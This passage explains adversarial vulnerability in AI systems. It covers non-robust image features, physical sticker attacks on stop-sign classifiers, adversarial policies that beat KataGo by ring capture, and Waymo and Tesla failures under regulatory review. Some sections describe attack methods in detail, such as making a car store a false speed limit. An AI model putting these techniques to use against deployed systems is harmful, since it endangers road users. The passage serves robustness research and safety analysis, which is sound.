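It is robust if it remains useful when an attacker picks the worst allowed change:

E[ min over allowed changes d of y × f(x + d) ] > 0

A non-robust feature helps predict an image's label, but small adversarial changes to the image can make it unreliable. Ordinary training does not favor robust features over non-robust ones, just as it does not favor the cow over the grass when both predict the label "cow".

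To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues first trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. They then picked a random new label for each training picture, for example "cat" for a picture of a dog. They altered the picture slightly until the network classified it as a cat, and added it to a new training set with the label "cat". To a person, the new training set looks like normal photographs with nonsensical labels.

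Finally, they trained a new network from scratch on the mislabelled set and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs. It classified many more of them correctly than it would have by guessing, even though cats in its training set were labelled "cat" only by coincidence.

The new labels were random, so the visible content of the training pictures, such as a dog's shape, gave no information about them. The second network could only have learned to recognize real cats from the small alterations. If these had merely triggered a malfunction in the first network, the second would have learned nothing that applied to real cats. The alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of cats.

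In another version, a fixed rule determined the new label from the old one, so that, for example, every picture of a dog was labeled "cat". A network that learned from shape would then label real dogs as cats. Networks trained on these pictures still did better than chance on the ordinary test.

In a companion experiment, the researchers used an adversarially trained network to construct pictures that kept the features this network relied on and as little else as possible. For each training picture, they started from an unrelated photograph and adjusted it until the robust network's last internal layer responded to both in nearly the same way. A new network trained on these pictures in the ordinary way was fairly accurate and also resisted attacks, even though its training had included no attacks. When they built the pictures with an ordinary network instead, the new network was accurate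 but had almost no resistance. Networks of other designs gave the same results, so it is unlikely that the pictures had encoded the first network's weights.

This account explains two of the earlier findings. Adversarial examples transfer between networks because networks trained on similar pictures learn similar non-robust features. Adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy because it stops a network from using information that predicts the label.

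This also makes adversarial vulnerability closely related to shortcut learning, although the background in the cow photographs is known to fail as a cue when a cow is photographed on a beach. The non-robust features worked on new pictures, but those pictures came from the same collection. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the features are general properties of cats or traces of how CIFAR-10's makers gathered and shrank their photographs.

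### Replies to the experiment

In a response to Ilyas and colleagues, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fooled a network without using non-robust features. A network trained on these images with the attacker's labels didn't learn to classify normal images, so some adversarial examples are bugs. Ilyas and colleagues agree, but argue that useful non-robust features are enough to keep networks vulnerable unless training discourages their use.

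Gabriel Goh pointed out that a feature could combine a robust signal, such as the shape of an ear, with a fragile signal unrelated to the label. The feature would predict the label because of the ear, and an attacker could reverse it through the fragile signal. It would then meet the formal definition of a useful non-robust feature, even though the fragile signal was useless. Ilyas and colleagues agree that their definition allows this but say that their experiment rules it out as an explanation. An attacker would have altered only the useless signal, so a network trained on the mislabelled pictures would have learned nothing about real photographs.

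*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) challenges the word "features" most directly. It examines whether non-robust features remain useful under other training methods, such as learning to fill in hidden parts of a picture without labels. It argues that they transfer poorly between methods, while robust features transfer well, and that non-robust features are better described as shortcuts tied to one training method. This limits what the 2019 result implies but does not refute it, because the networks that people attack are mostly classifiers trained on labels.

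*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical reply, accepts that the features predict labels and asks whether those features are artefacts or real properties of objects.

### Effects on people

Several experiments have found that adversarial changes to images affect human judgement, which suggests that non-robust features are not wholly invisible to people.

Elsayed and colleagues showed in 2018 that pictures altered to fool ordinary networks could also fool people. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, this happened only when viewers had limited time, and they recognised the original object when they could look for longer. People may rely more on the quick cues that networks use when they get only a brief glance. Volunteers in the leg-counting study similarly defaulted to the usual number of legs when they saw an animal for a fifth of a second.

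In 2023, Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and measured a subtler effect. They showed people two altered versions of a picture and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even though neither looked much like a cat. The changes shifted their judgement slightly but did not make them misidentify anything.

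Gaziv and colleagues found in 2023 that small changes to high-resolution photographs misled people more easily when they were designed to fool networks with adversarial training than when they were designed to fool ordinary networks. Extra viewing time doesn't always help people classify these pictures correctly. The 2023 finding fits the account by Ilyas and colleagues, because an attacker who can no longer exploit fragile patterns has to change something that people can also see. It also fits the invalid pictures from CIFAR-10, where the attack on a robust network sometimes added a recognisable object of another class.

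Some studies ask people to guess what label a machine gave to an adversarial picture. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* reports that people agreed with the machine well above chance for two methods of making such pictures. This agreement doesn't show that the pictures fooled people, because someone may notice that a pattern faintly resembles a guitar without being inclined to call it one.

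People and networks seem to share some sensitivities, but to very different degrees. A change of 8/255 reduces an undefended network's accuracy from about 95% to zero, and nobody has shown a comparable drop in people who have time to look. The comparison is uneven, though, because researchers can compute a network's gradients but not a person's, so the pictures that sway people were designed for networks and happen to affect people too.

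### Altered road signs

In all these experiments, the attacker controls the exact pixel values the network receives, but someone who wants to deceive a car's camera can only change the scene in front of it. The change has to survive printing, weather and shadows, and work from many distances and angles.

Eykholt and colleagues showed in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018) that a physical change to a stop sign could make a classifier misread it. They searched for a pattern that would work across many views of the sign and applied it as a few black and white stickers. The classifier then read the sign as a speed limit sign in most of the frames they filmed from a moving car. People could see the stickers plainly but would probably have taken them for graffiti. The classifier was an academic network that the researchers had trained themselves. It only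 had to name a sign that was already in the picture, not find one in a street or decide what the car should do.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented in 2025, tested published attacks against the sign recognition systems in commercially available cars. Some attacks worked every time on a particular function of a particular system, but most of that success did not carry over to other systems. The overall success rate was therefore much lower than academic results had suggested.

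Part of the reason may be that adversarial examples transfer only imperfectly, as the earliest experiments had shown. Another likely cause, according to the 2025 study, is that commercial systems keep a recognised sign in memory until the car has passed its location. An attacker who wants to hide a stop sign must therefore fool the system in every frame in which it might recognise the sign.

Suppose a car films a sign in 20 frames, and an attack has a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each one. That is a very successful attack by the usual academic measure. If the frames were independent, the chance of hiding the sign in all 20 would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Real frames are not independent, because a sticker that works at one distance probably works at a similar one, so the true figure could be much higher.

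The same memory makes it easier to trick the car into registering a sign that doesn't exist. An attack that makes the system detect a false speed limit in only 10% of frames would succeed at least once in 20 frames about 88% of the time, and the car would then store the false limit. Requiring several consecutive detections before accepting a sign would make this attack harder, but it would also give an attacker more chances to hide a real sign.

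## How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

An adversarial policy is a strategy trained to make one particular opponent fail in a game or shared environment. An attacker in a board game can only make legal moves, so it has less freedom than someone who attacks a car's camera and can change what the camera records. Early adversarial policies defeated simulated robots that weren't especially good at their tasks, so the robots' lack of skill could have explained the result. That explanation doesn't work for KataGo's losses, because KataGo plays Go far better than any person.

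In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures an enemy group by occupying every empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass in succession, and the player who controls more of the board wins.

### How KataGo learns and chooses moves

KataGo's neural network has two main outputs for any position. The policy is a probability for each possible next move, and the value is an estimate of the chance of winning. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is about as good as a weak professional when it uses the policy alone.

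It becomes much stronger when it searches ahead. The search builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. It follows a promising move, then a promising reply, and so on until it reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet, which the network evaluates. Each of these steps is a visit. At every branch, the search follows the move with the highest score on this formula:

V + a × P × √N / (1 + n)

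V is the average value of the positions examined so far after that move, and P is the policy's probability for the move. N is the number of positions examined after all the moves at that branch, n is the number examined after this one (its visits), and a is a constant that controls how widely the search explores. Suppose a is 1 and N is 100. A move with a value of 0.60, a probability of 0.50 and 80 visits scores 0.66. A move with a value of 0.55, a probability of 0.10 and 4 visits scores 0.75, so the search tries the second move next. When the search ends, KataGo usually plays the move with the most visits.

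KataGo learns by playing millions of games against itself. The training program adjusts the network so that its policy matches the moves the search rated highest and its value predicts who won. A better network makes the search stronger, which produces better games to learn from. Wang and colleagues estimate that the 2022 version was superhuman at about 128 or more visits per move.

An idealised form of self-play provably converges on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Real self-play has no such guarantee, partly because a game can contain loops of strategies that each beat the next, as in rock-paper-scissors. Czarnecki and others argued in 2020 that these loops become rarer as players improve in real games like Go, which would make a program as strong as KataGo hard to exploit.

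### Training against a frozen copy

Wang and colleagues trained a new program, called the adversary, by having it play against a copy of KataGo with fixed weights instead of against itself. They trained the adversary only on its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to the weights.

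The adversary's network was much smaller than KataGo's and started with random weights. It would have lost almost every game against KataGo at full strength, so the researchers first trained it against an early, weak version. Whenever the adversary won often enough, they moved on to a stronger version. Later they increased KataGo's search step by step to 131,072 visits per move.

The final adversary trained on about a million games, less than 2% of the number used to train KataGo. Its training used about 14% as much compute as KataGo's, because games against an opponent that searches heavily take a lot of compute to generate. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) put the share at 10% in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, using a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute.

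### Winning by a premature pass

Wang and colleagues trained their first adversary with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. The adversary secured one corner and scattered stones across the rest of the board, which KataGo dominated. When KataGo then passed, the adversary passed too and won on points.

That outcome depends on the scoring rules. At the end of a game, human players usually agree which stones are dead, meaning their owner could not save them, and remove those stones before counting. Tromp-Taylor rules, a simple set for computer Go, leave out this step. An empty area that borders stones of both colours counts for neither player, so KataGo loses most of its territory when a few stray enemy stones are left inside it.

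Some people therefore suspected that KataGo had passed as a sensible human would and had lost on a technicality. Wang and colleagues reply that they set KataGo to play by Tromp-Taylor rules, which were at least as common in its training as any other rule set, and turned off its options for human-style play. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after its last move, but it won only three. The adversary's small network predicted the results almost perfectly, so the positions weren't inherently too hard for a neural network to judge.

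This answers the objection about rules well, but the exploit is still weak evidence about superhuman play because it stopped working once KataGo used 32 or more visits per move. The researchers also blocked it completely by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still affect the result. But this fix created a new weakness. KataGo now had to move even in positions where whichever side moves first loses stones, and another adversary learned to set up such positions.

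### Capturing a ring of stones

The researchers then trained a second adversary against the version of KataGo that could not pass early. It first places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from the outside and fills the empty points next to it until it captures the whole ring. Losing so many stones decides the game under any ordinary scoring rules.

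KataGo could prevent this by capturing the small group inside the ring first, which an amateur can do easily. It doesn't, and it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

The adversary won all 1,048 of its games when KataGo played without search. Against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move and no restriction on passing, it won 97.3% of 1,000 games. It won 82% of 50 games at one million visits and 72% of 50 games at ten million. With so few games, the true rate at ten million visits could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 83%. At that setting, KataGo needs more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary succeeded only on boards of at least 12 by 12 points, which have enough room for the ring.

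Search offers limited protection because it relies on the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches. If the network wrongly rates the ring as safe, the search corrects the mistake only if it reaches the capture. And if the policy gives a low probability to the move that saves the ring, the search will rarely visit that move.

A Go expert on the team examined ten lost games and found the last position in each where KataGo could still have won. KataGo had chosen a losing move in all ten positions with 1,600 visits, but it preferred a winning move in eight with 500,000. After the adversary adapted to heavier search in its own training, KataGo's last chance to win came about eight moves before the capture, compared with six for an earlier version. KataGo still chose a losing move with a billion visits in five positions from games it had lost with a million visits per move.

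### A strategy that people can copy

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to build the ring himself. Without computer help, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the Go server KGS, a version of KataGo that his team had not set up. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the method against several leading programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt.

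The adversary itself did much worse against programs it had not trained on. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Its search still predicted KataGo's replies, so it planned for moves that its new opponents didn't play. Pelrine could respond to the moves his opponent made. The wins by human players are therefore a better guide to how widespread the weakness is than the 6.1%, which measures how well one specialised attacker performs against an unfamiliar opponent.

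The adversary ranked around 17 kyu on KGS, a beginner's level, after more than 2,300 games against the public. As in rock-paper-scissors, amateurs can beat the adversary, the adversary can beat KataGo, and KataGo can beat amateurs.

The Elo system, which rates players by their results, can't represent such a loop. It assumes that a player rated D points higher wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)). Tseng and colleagues estimate that the 2022 version of KataGo has a rating of about 5,100 with 4,096 visits, whereas the highest rating any human had reached by May 2024 was 3,877. To win 97.3% of its games against KataGo, the adversary would need a rating of about 5,700, and the amateurs who beat the adversary would need even higher ratings. The loop is also the best evidence that the adversary exploits a specific weakness and has not just found a way to play Go well with less computation.

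### Three defences

KataGo's developer, David Wu, was the first to try a defence. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games began from positions in which an opponent was building such a ring, and he later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary could no longer win any of 50 games against KataGo at just 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new version, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

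Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences, training new attackers against each. These are the results for the attackers that held up best against heavy search, all of which capture rings:

| Defender | Attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits | Attacker's compute as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | 97% | – | 10% |
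| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more positions | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | – | 78% | 467% |

Further training raised the original adversary's win rate against the first kind of defence from 0% to as much as 92%, though the rate was lower at heavy search (see table). The researchers also found an unrelated exploit in the December 2023 version of KataGo. KataGo gave away two stones as if it could take one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier board position made that recapture illegal. The adversary that used this exploit won 91% of games when KataGo searched with 512 visits, but did much worse when KataGo searched more.

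Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. Against the May 2024 version, the ring attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%, and the other attacker won none of 200 games at 512 visits. But Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which built a larger, oblong ring and won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits. The attacker's extra training took less than 1% of the compute used to train the May version. The 9% in the table also includes the training of the earlier attackers it was based on.

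KataGo learned to handle the rings it trained on, but not rings of other shapes. Its problem was therefore not just that it had never seen a ring in training. However, less than 1% of its training games started from ring positions, so it might simply have needed more examples.

The second defence tested that possibility with a form of adversarial training, which researchers also use to protect image classifiers. In each of nine rounds, the defender played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against the improved defender. The defender learned to beat each attacker in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, but it rarely won every game, even though the attackers played very poor Go.

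The defender remained vulnerable to an attacker that had no part in the nine rounds. This attacker started from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned to build rings. It won 81% of games at 512 visits after using less than 5% of the defender's compute, and it too ended up capturing rings. Much more practice against a succession of attackers therefore did not remove the vulnerability. The attackers varied the ring's size, its location and the stones inside it. These differences barely matter to a person who knows the trick, but the defender had to learn to handle each one separately.

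The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network combines information from neighbouring points, so information about one side of a large ring must pass through many layers to reach the other. Wu had suggested that KataGo's network learned to judge a group's safety from local patterns that fail for large groups. A vision transformer can link distant parts of the board directly. Tseng and colleagues trained one by self-play, and it won two of three games against professionals.

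The transformer had the same weakness, so convolution is not a necessary cause. Without any training against the transformer, the original adversary won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The attacker's share of compute in the table is so large because the researchers trained the transformer only briefly. A much deeper transformer might do better, but this one misjudged a ring even on an 11 by 11 board, where the distances are short.

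### Self-play as a suspected cause

Self-play is the most obvious feature the vulnerable programs still share, and Tseng and colleagues consider it a likely cause. A program that plays against itself faces an opponent with the same blind spots. If neither side can attack a ring effectively, rings survive, and the value network learns from the results that they are safe. The program is then unlikely to try the attack that would expose the mistake.

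This explanation fits the evidence, but the researchers reached it by elimination and did not test it directly. It does not easily account for the nine-round defender. Almost a fifth of that program's new training games were against an opponent that attacked rings, and those games should have helped more if a lack of such opponents were the whole problem. The way neural networks generalise from examples may also contribute, and Tseng and colleagues leave open the possibility that the weakness comes from deep learning more generally.

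A better test would be to train an equally strong program with a method that exposes it to more varied opponents. Some methods maintain a population of players with different strategies. DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego, instead uses a form of self-play designed to approach a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Tseng and colleagues suggest that such methods might find the ring attack and remove the weakness without anyone pointing it out.

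### The attacker's access and costs

The attackers in these experiments had advantages that a real opponent might lack. They could play as many games as they needed against a program that never changed, and could run its network on any position. A company that kept its network private, limited the number of games or updated its program often would be harder to attack in this way. Updated versions of KataGo defeated each existing attacker until the researchers trained a new one.

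Keeping a network private does not fully protect it, however. Pelrine beat a program that he had not trained against, and others did the same to FineArt, whose network is private. An attacker can find a weakness in a public program and then try to exploit it in a private one, although this works much better when a person adapts the strategy.

Defence also makes attacks harder. The new attacker that won 81% of games against the nine-round defender at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, and it had stopped improving. Wang and colleagues think it plausible that much more adversarial training could eventually make KataGo impractical to exploit. But an attacker's lack of progress doesn't prove a program is safe. The original adversary also made little progress for the equivalent of a few hundred days on one graphics processor before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against heavy search.

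Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training the defender. Defending against a known attack therefore takes much less compute than finding the next one. The final attacker still won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits.

Tseng and colleagues also propose a standard that doesn't depend on the resources an attack requires. To meet it, a program must never lose a game through a blunder that a person of ordinary skill would reliably avoid. None of the defended programs met this standard. The newest version of KataGo they tested dates from May 2024, when the project began to release larger and stronger networks, so these results don't establish how well later versions resist a new attacker.

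### Other games

Search also partly protected a copy of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by self-play. Timbers and others independently trained an opponent against this copy. According to Wang and colleagues, the opponent won 90% of games when the copy played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits per move.

Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, reports a comparable result for Legends of Code and Magic, a card game designed for AI competitions. Its leading program, ByteRL, doesn't search. An attacker trained against a frozen copy of ByteRL won about 90% of games. Rubin then built programs that search, which requires them to guess the opponent's hidden cards. The same kind of attack won 62% of games against a version that considered 16 possible sets of hidden cards, and 69% against one that considered 64. Searching made the programs much harder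 to exploit, but considering more sets of cards did not help further.

The evidence from chess concerns inconsistent evaluations rather than lost games. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating the board by 180 degrees doesn't change who is winning. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which two leading chess programs, Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, sometimes evaluated such equivalent positions differently. In later tests, Stockfish was much more consistent when it searched more deeply.

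Hu and colleagues gave a similar test to six language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even the most consistent model's ratings of the original and rotated positions were within three pawns of each other in only 10.6% of 500 pairs, and the models often misclassified legal rotated positions as illegal. An opponent might be able to exploit inconsistent evaluations, but Hu and colleagues did not train one to do so.

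## Failures of driving systems

KataGo lost to opponents that had searched for its weaknesses, but a driving system can fail without an opponent because cars eventually encounter flooded underpasses, dead traffic lights and recently closed lanes in ordinary driving. Attacks such as altered road signs are possible, but most of the failures that American regulators have examined involved no attacker.

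Most of the recent cases concern two companies. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. Its system is at Level 4 on the industry's scale of automation, meaning it does all the driving within a restricted area or set of conditions and must stop safely by itself if something fails. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is at Level 2. It steers, accelerates and brakes, but a driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any time.

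### Perceiving, predicting and planning

A driving system typically runs through three stages many times a second. In the perception stage, neural networks turn readings from cameras and, in many cars, radar and laser scanners into a list of nearby objects, with each object's position, speed and class, such as "cyclist". In the prediction stage, other networks estimate where each object could go over the next few seconds, often as several possible paths with a probability for each. In the planning stage, the system scores the car's own possible paths for collision risk, legality, comfort and progress, then steers and brakes to follow the best one.

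Developers train the perception and prediction networks on recorded driving. Engineers used to write most of the planning stage by hand as rules and scores, but developers now train much of it too. Tesla has described recent versions of FSD as a single network that turns camera images into steering and pedal commands. When the stages are separate, investigators can often tell which one failed.

A driverless car can also get help from people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but doesn't regulate cars, defines remote assistance in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) as information or advice that a person elsewhere gives to a driverless car. The person answers a question or suggests a manoeuvre, and the car still steers itself.

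### The long tail

The long tail consists of situations that are each rare but together common. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of odd situation, and each occurs about once in 10 million miles. A car would meet one of them every 1,000 miles on average, and after 100 million miles its engineers would have seen almost all of them.

If there were another 10,000 kinds of situation that each occur once in a billion miles, the engineers would have seen only about 10% of them in the same 100 million miles. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week. A fleet of that size would meet these rarer situations about 20 times a week, and most would be of a kind its engineers had never seen.

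Rare situations are also a problem in training, because a situation that makes up a millionth of the recorded driving contributes almost nothing to the average loss. Engineers try to compensate by collecting some rare cases and simulating others, but they have to know which cases to look for.

Driving systems encounter new rare situations when they start using new kinds of road. When Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master", according to Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. His colleague Tekedra Mawakana described a school-bus violation that September as an "edge case" and said that freeways have different ones.

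### The death in Tempe

The best-known failure of perception and prediction occurred in March 2018, when a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The NTSB found in 2019 that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. At about 44 miles per hour, the car was then roughly 110 metres away, and hard braking would have stopped it in about 30 metres.

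The system never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design didn't allow for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. It repeatedly switched her classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. After each switch, it ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path. An object with no history appears stationary, so the system kept failing to predict that she would walk into the car's lane.

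Uber's driving system calculated that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency action to prevent hard braking for false alarms, and the system sounded a warning only 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's weak safety procedures and poor supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors. The software error therefore became fatal only because the driver failed to catch it. The confusion over classes would have mattered little on most trips, when the software classifies each object consistently and pedestrians cross where the designers expected.

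### Flooded roads

Most of what outsiders know about later failures comes from regulators' files, which differ in how much they establish. NHTSA, which regulates car safety, opens a preliminary evaluation when complaints or crash reports suggest a possible defect. Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* explains that the agency upgrades this to an engineering analysis once it has enough information to suggest that the problem may be real and significant. Neither step establishes that a defect exists. In a recall report, the manufacturer acknowledges a defect, but it also supplies the explanation of the cause.

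Waymo filed a safety recall report in May 2026 covering 3,791 vehicles. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car had come to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. SFist, a San Francisco news site, reported that the water swept the car into a creek in San Antonio.

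Perception had worked at least in part, since the system had detected the danger. The failure was in choosing how to respond. Waymo doesn't publish how its planner weighs such risks, but an invented example shows how a correct warning can lead to the wrong action. Suppose the planner assigns a penalty of 1 to stopping in a fast lane, where another vehicle might hit the car from behind, and 10 to driving into deep water. If the perception system estimates a 5% chance that the water is deep, driving on has an expected penalty of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. That is less than 1, so the car drives on.

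Raising the penalty for driving into deep water to 100 would make the car stop, because the expected penalty for driving on would rise to 5. But the car would also stop for any puddle with more than a 1% chance of being deep. SFist suggested that Waymo may have overcompensated for earlier versions, some of which stopped completely in traffic because of small puddles.

Waymo's first remedy didn't change this decision. On the day of the incident, the company began using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that might flood. It was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report. In May, it also paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026).

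### Stopped school buses

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped beside such a bus and then drove around it while students were getting off. ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* quotes Waymo's explanation that the lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's angle.

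In October, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. Given how many miles the fleet was driving, the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had happened before. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. In one of them, a car passed a stopped bus while a student was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

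Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 because the cars sometimes stopped waiting for a school bus and drove on. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes this behaviour to an interaction between prediction and planning. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and it had not caused this problem before. A software release on 20 August changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, a waiting car sometimes calculated that it was blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, and moved on to clear the road.

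Each part was reasonable for ordinary traffic. A car that is blocking a city bus should move, and better predictions should help it detect when it is blocking one. Passing most tests of either part would not have shown how the two together would make the car behave near a stopped school bus.

Waymo knew of 12 citations connected with its cars driving around stopped school buses, all between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions. The company installed a fix in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, but by 1 December Austin had recorded another violation, its twentieth. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the Austin school district had asked Waymo to stop driving while students were getting on and off buses and that, according to the district's spokesperson, the company refused.

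A case from 12 January 2026 had a different cause, a remote agent's mistake. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing and its stop arms out, and was the first vehicle to do so. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

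Five human drivers passed the same bus, four of them before the agent replied. Surveys of American school-bus drivers imply that people make this mistake tens of millions of times a year. Stopping correctly and then leaving too early is a less familiar mistake.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced a recall query, RQ26006, into whether Waymo's fix had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after November 2025, when Waymo had finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. NHTSA has not yet decided whether the fix was inadequate.

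Both statements can be true if the later incidents mostly happened between November and March. Waymo's reply is reasonably good evidence of improvement. At the earlier rate of 12 citations in about seven weeks, the company would have received more than 30 in the roughly 20 school weeks since the end of March. But citations depend on cameras and on officials who pursue the footage, so a lack of citations doesn't prove that the violations stopped.

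### Closed freeway lanes

Similarly, Waymo cars failed in construction zones, and failed again after a fix. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and entered planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes for the problem. The system may have failed to recognise the construction zone (a perception error), given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards (a planning error), or done both. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles, changed the software to address both causes, and made more remote assistance available to cars that enter construction zones. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

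On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The department determined that the cars posed an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*).

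The regulator has moved from investigating to making a finding, though the finding concerns the risk to road workers rather than an actual injury. Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions. It also suspended its freeway service in other states.

### When many cars need help at once

Remote assistance works best when only a few cars need help at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across parts of the city, and many Waymo cars stalled and added to the gridlock. According to SFist, Waymo said its remote staff had been overwhelmed by simultaneous requests from the cars to confirm how to proceed at the dark junctions.

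American drivers learn to treat an intersection without working lights as an all-way stop, so crossing one is not especially difficult. Waymo said that its cars were designed to treat these intersections the same way and crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. The cars sometimes sent a request for confirmation first, which was a sensible precaution as long as such intersections were rare.

Suppose 1,000 cars each send one question an hour to 20 agents, and each agent needs 30 seconds to answer one. The agents can answer 2,400 questions an hour, more than twice as many as they receive. If a power cut makes each car send ten questions an hour, the agents can answer fewer than a quarter of them. The cars still waiting block the road, which creates new difficulties for the others.

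### Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021 and now relies on cameras, which glare, fog or dust can obscure. FSD includes a system that is supposed to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras. In October 2024, after four reported crashes, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of how FSD performs in poor visibility. When it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis in March 2026, it had linked nine crashes to the problem, one of them fatal.

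NHTSA's engineering analysis EA26002 (2026) examines whether Tesla's FSD detects its own loss of visibility and warns the driver in time to respond. The analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* quotes the agency as observing that in several crashes FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla's analysis indicated that a software update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it.

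The analysis was still open on 2 July 2026, when NHTSA asked Tesla for more data in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency had not concluded that FSD was defective. If the concern proves justified, the failure will be serious because FSD relies on the driver as its backup, and the driver can't compensate for a problem that the car doesn't report.

In a separate investigation opened in October 2025, NHTSA is examining allegations that cars using FSD ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. The investigation covers 2.9 million vehicles and had grown from 58 reported incidents to 62 complaints by December. *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott, 2026) reports that Tesla then received an extension until 23 February 2026 to answer the agency's questions.

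The evidence is thinner still for Tesla's own robotaxis. In October 2026, NHTSA opened a review of a petition alleging that they speed in school zones. According to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), the supporting evidence was three links to video footage. The review will decide only whether to grant the request for an investigation.

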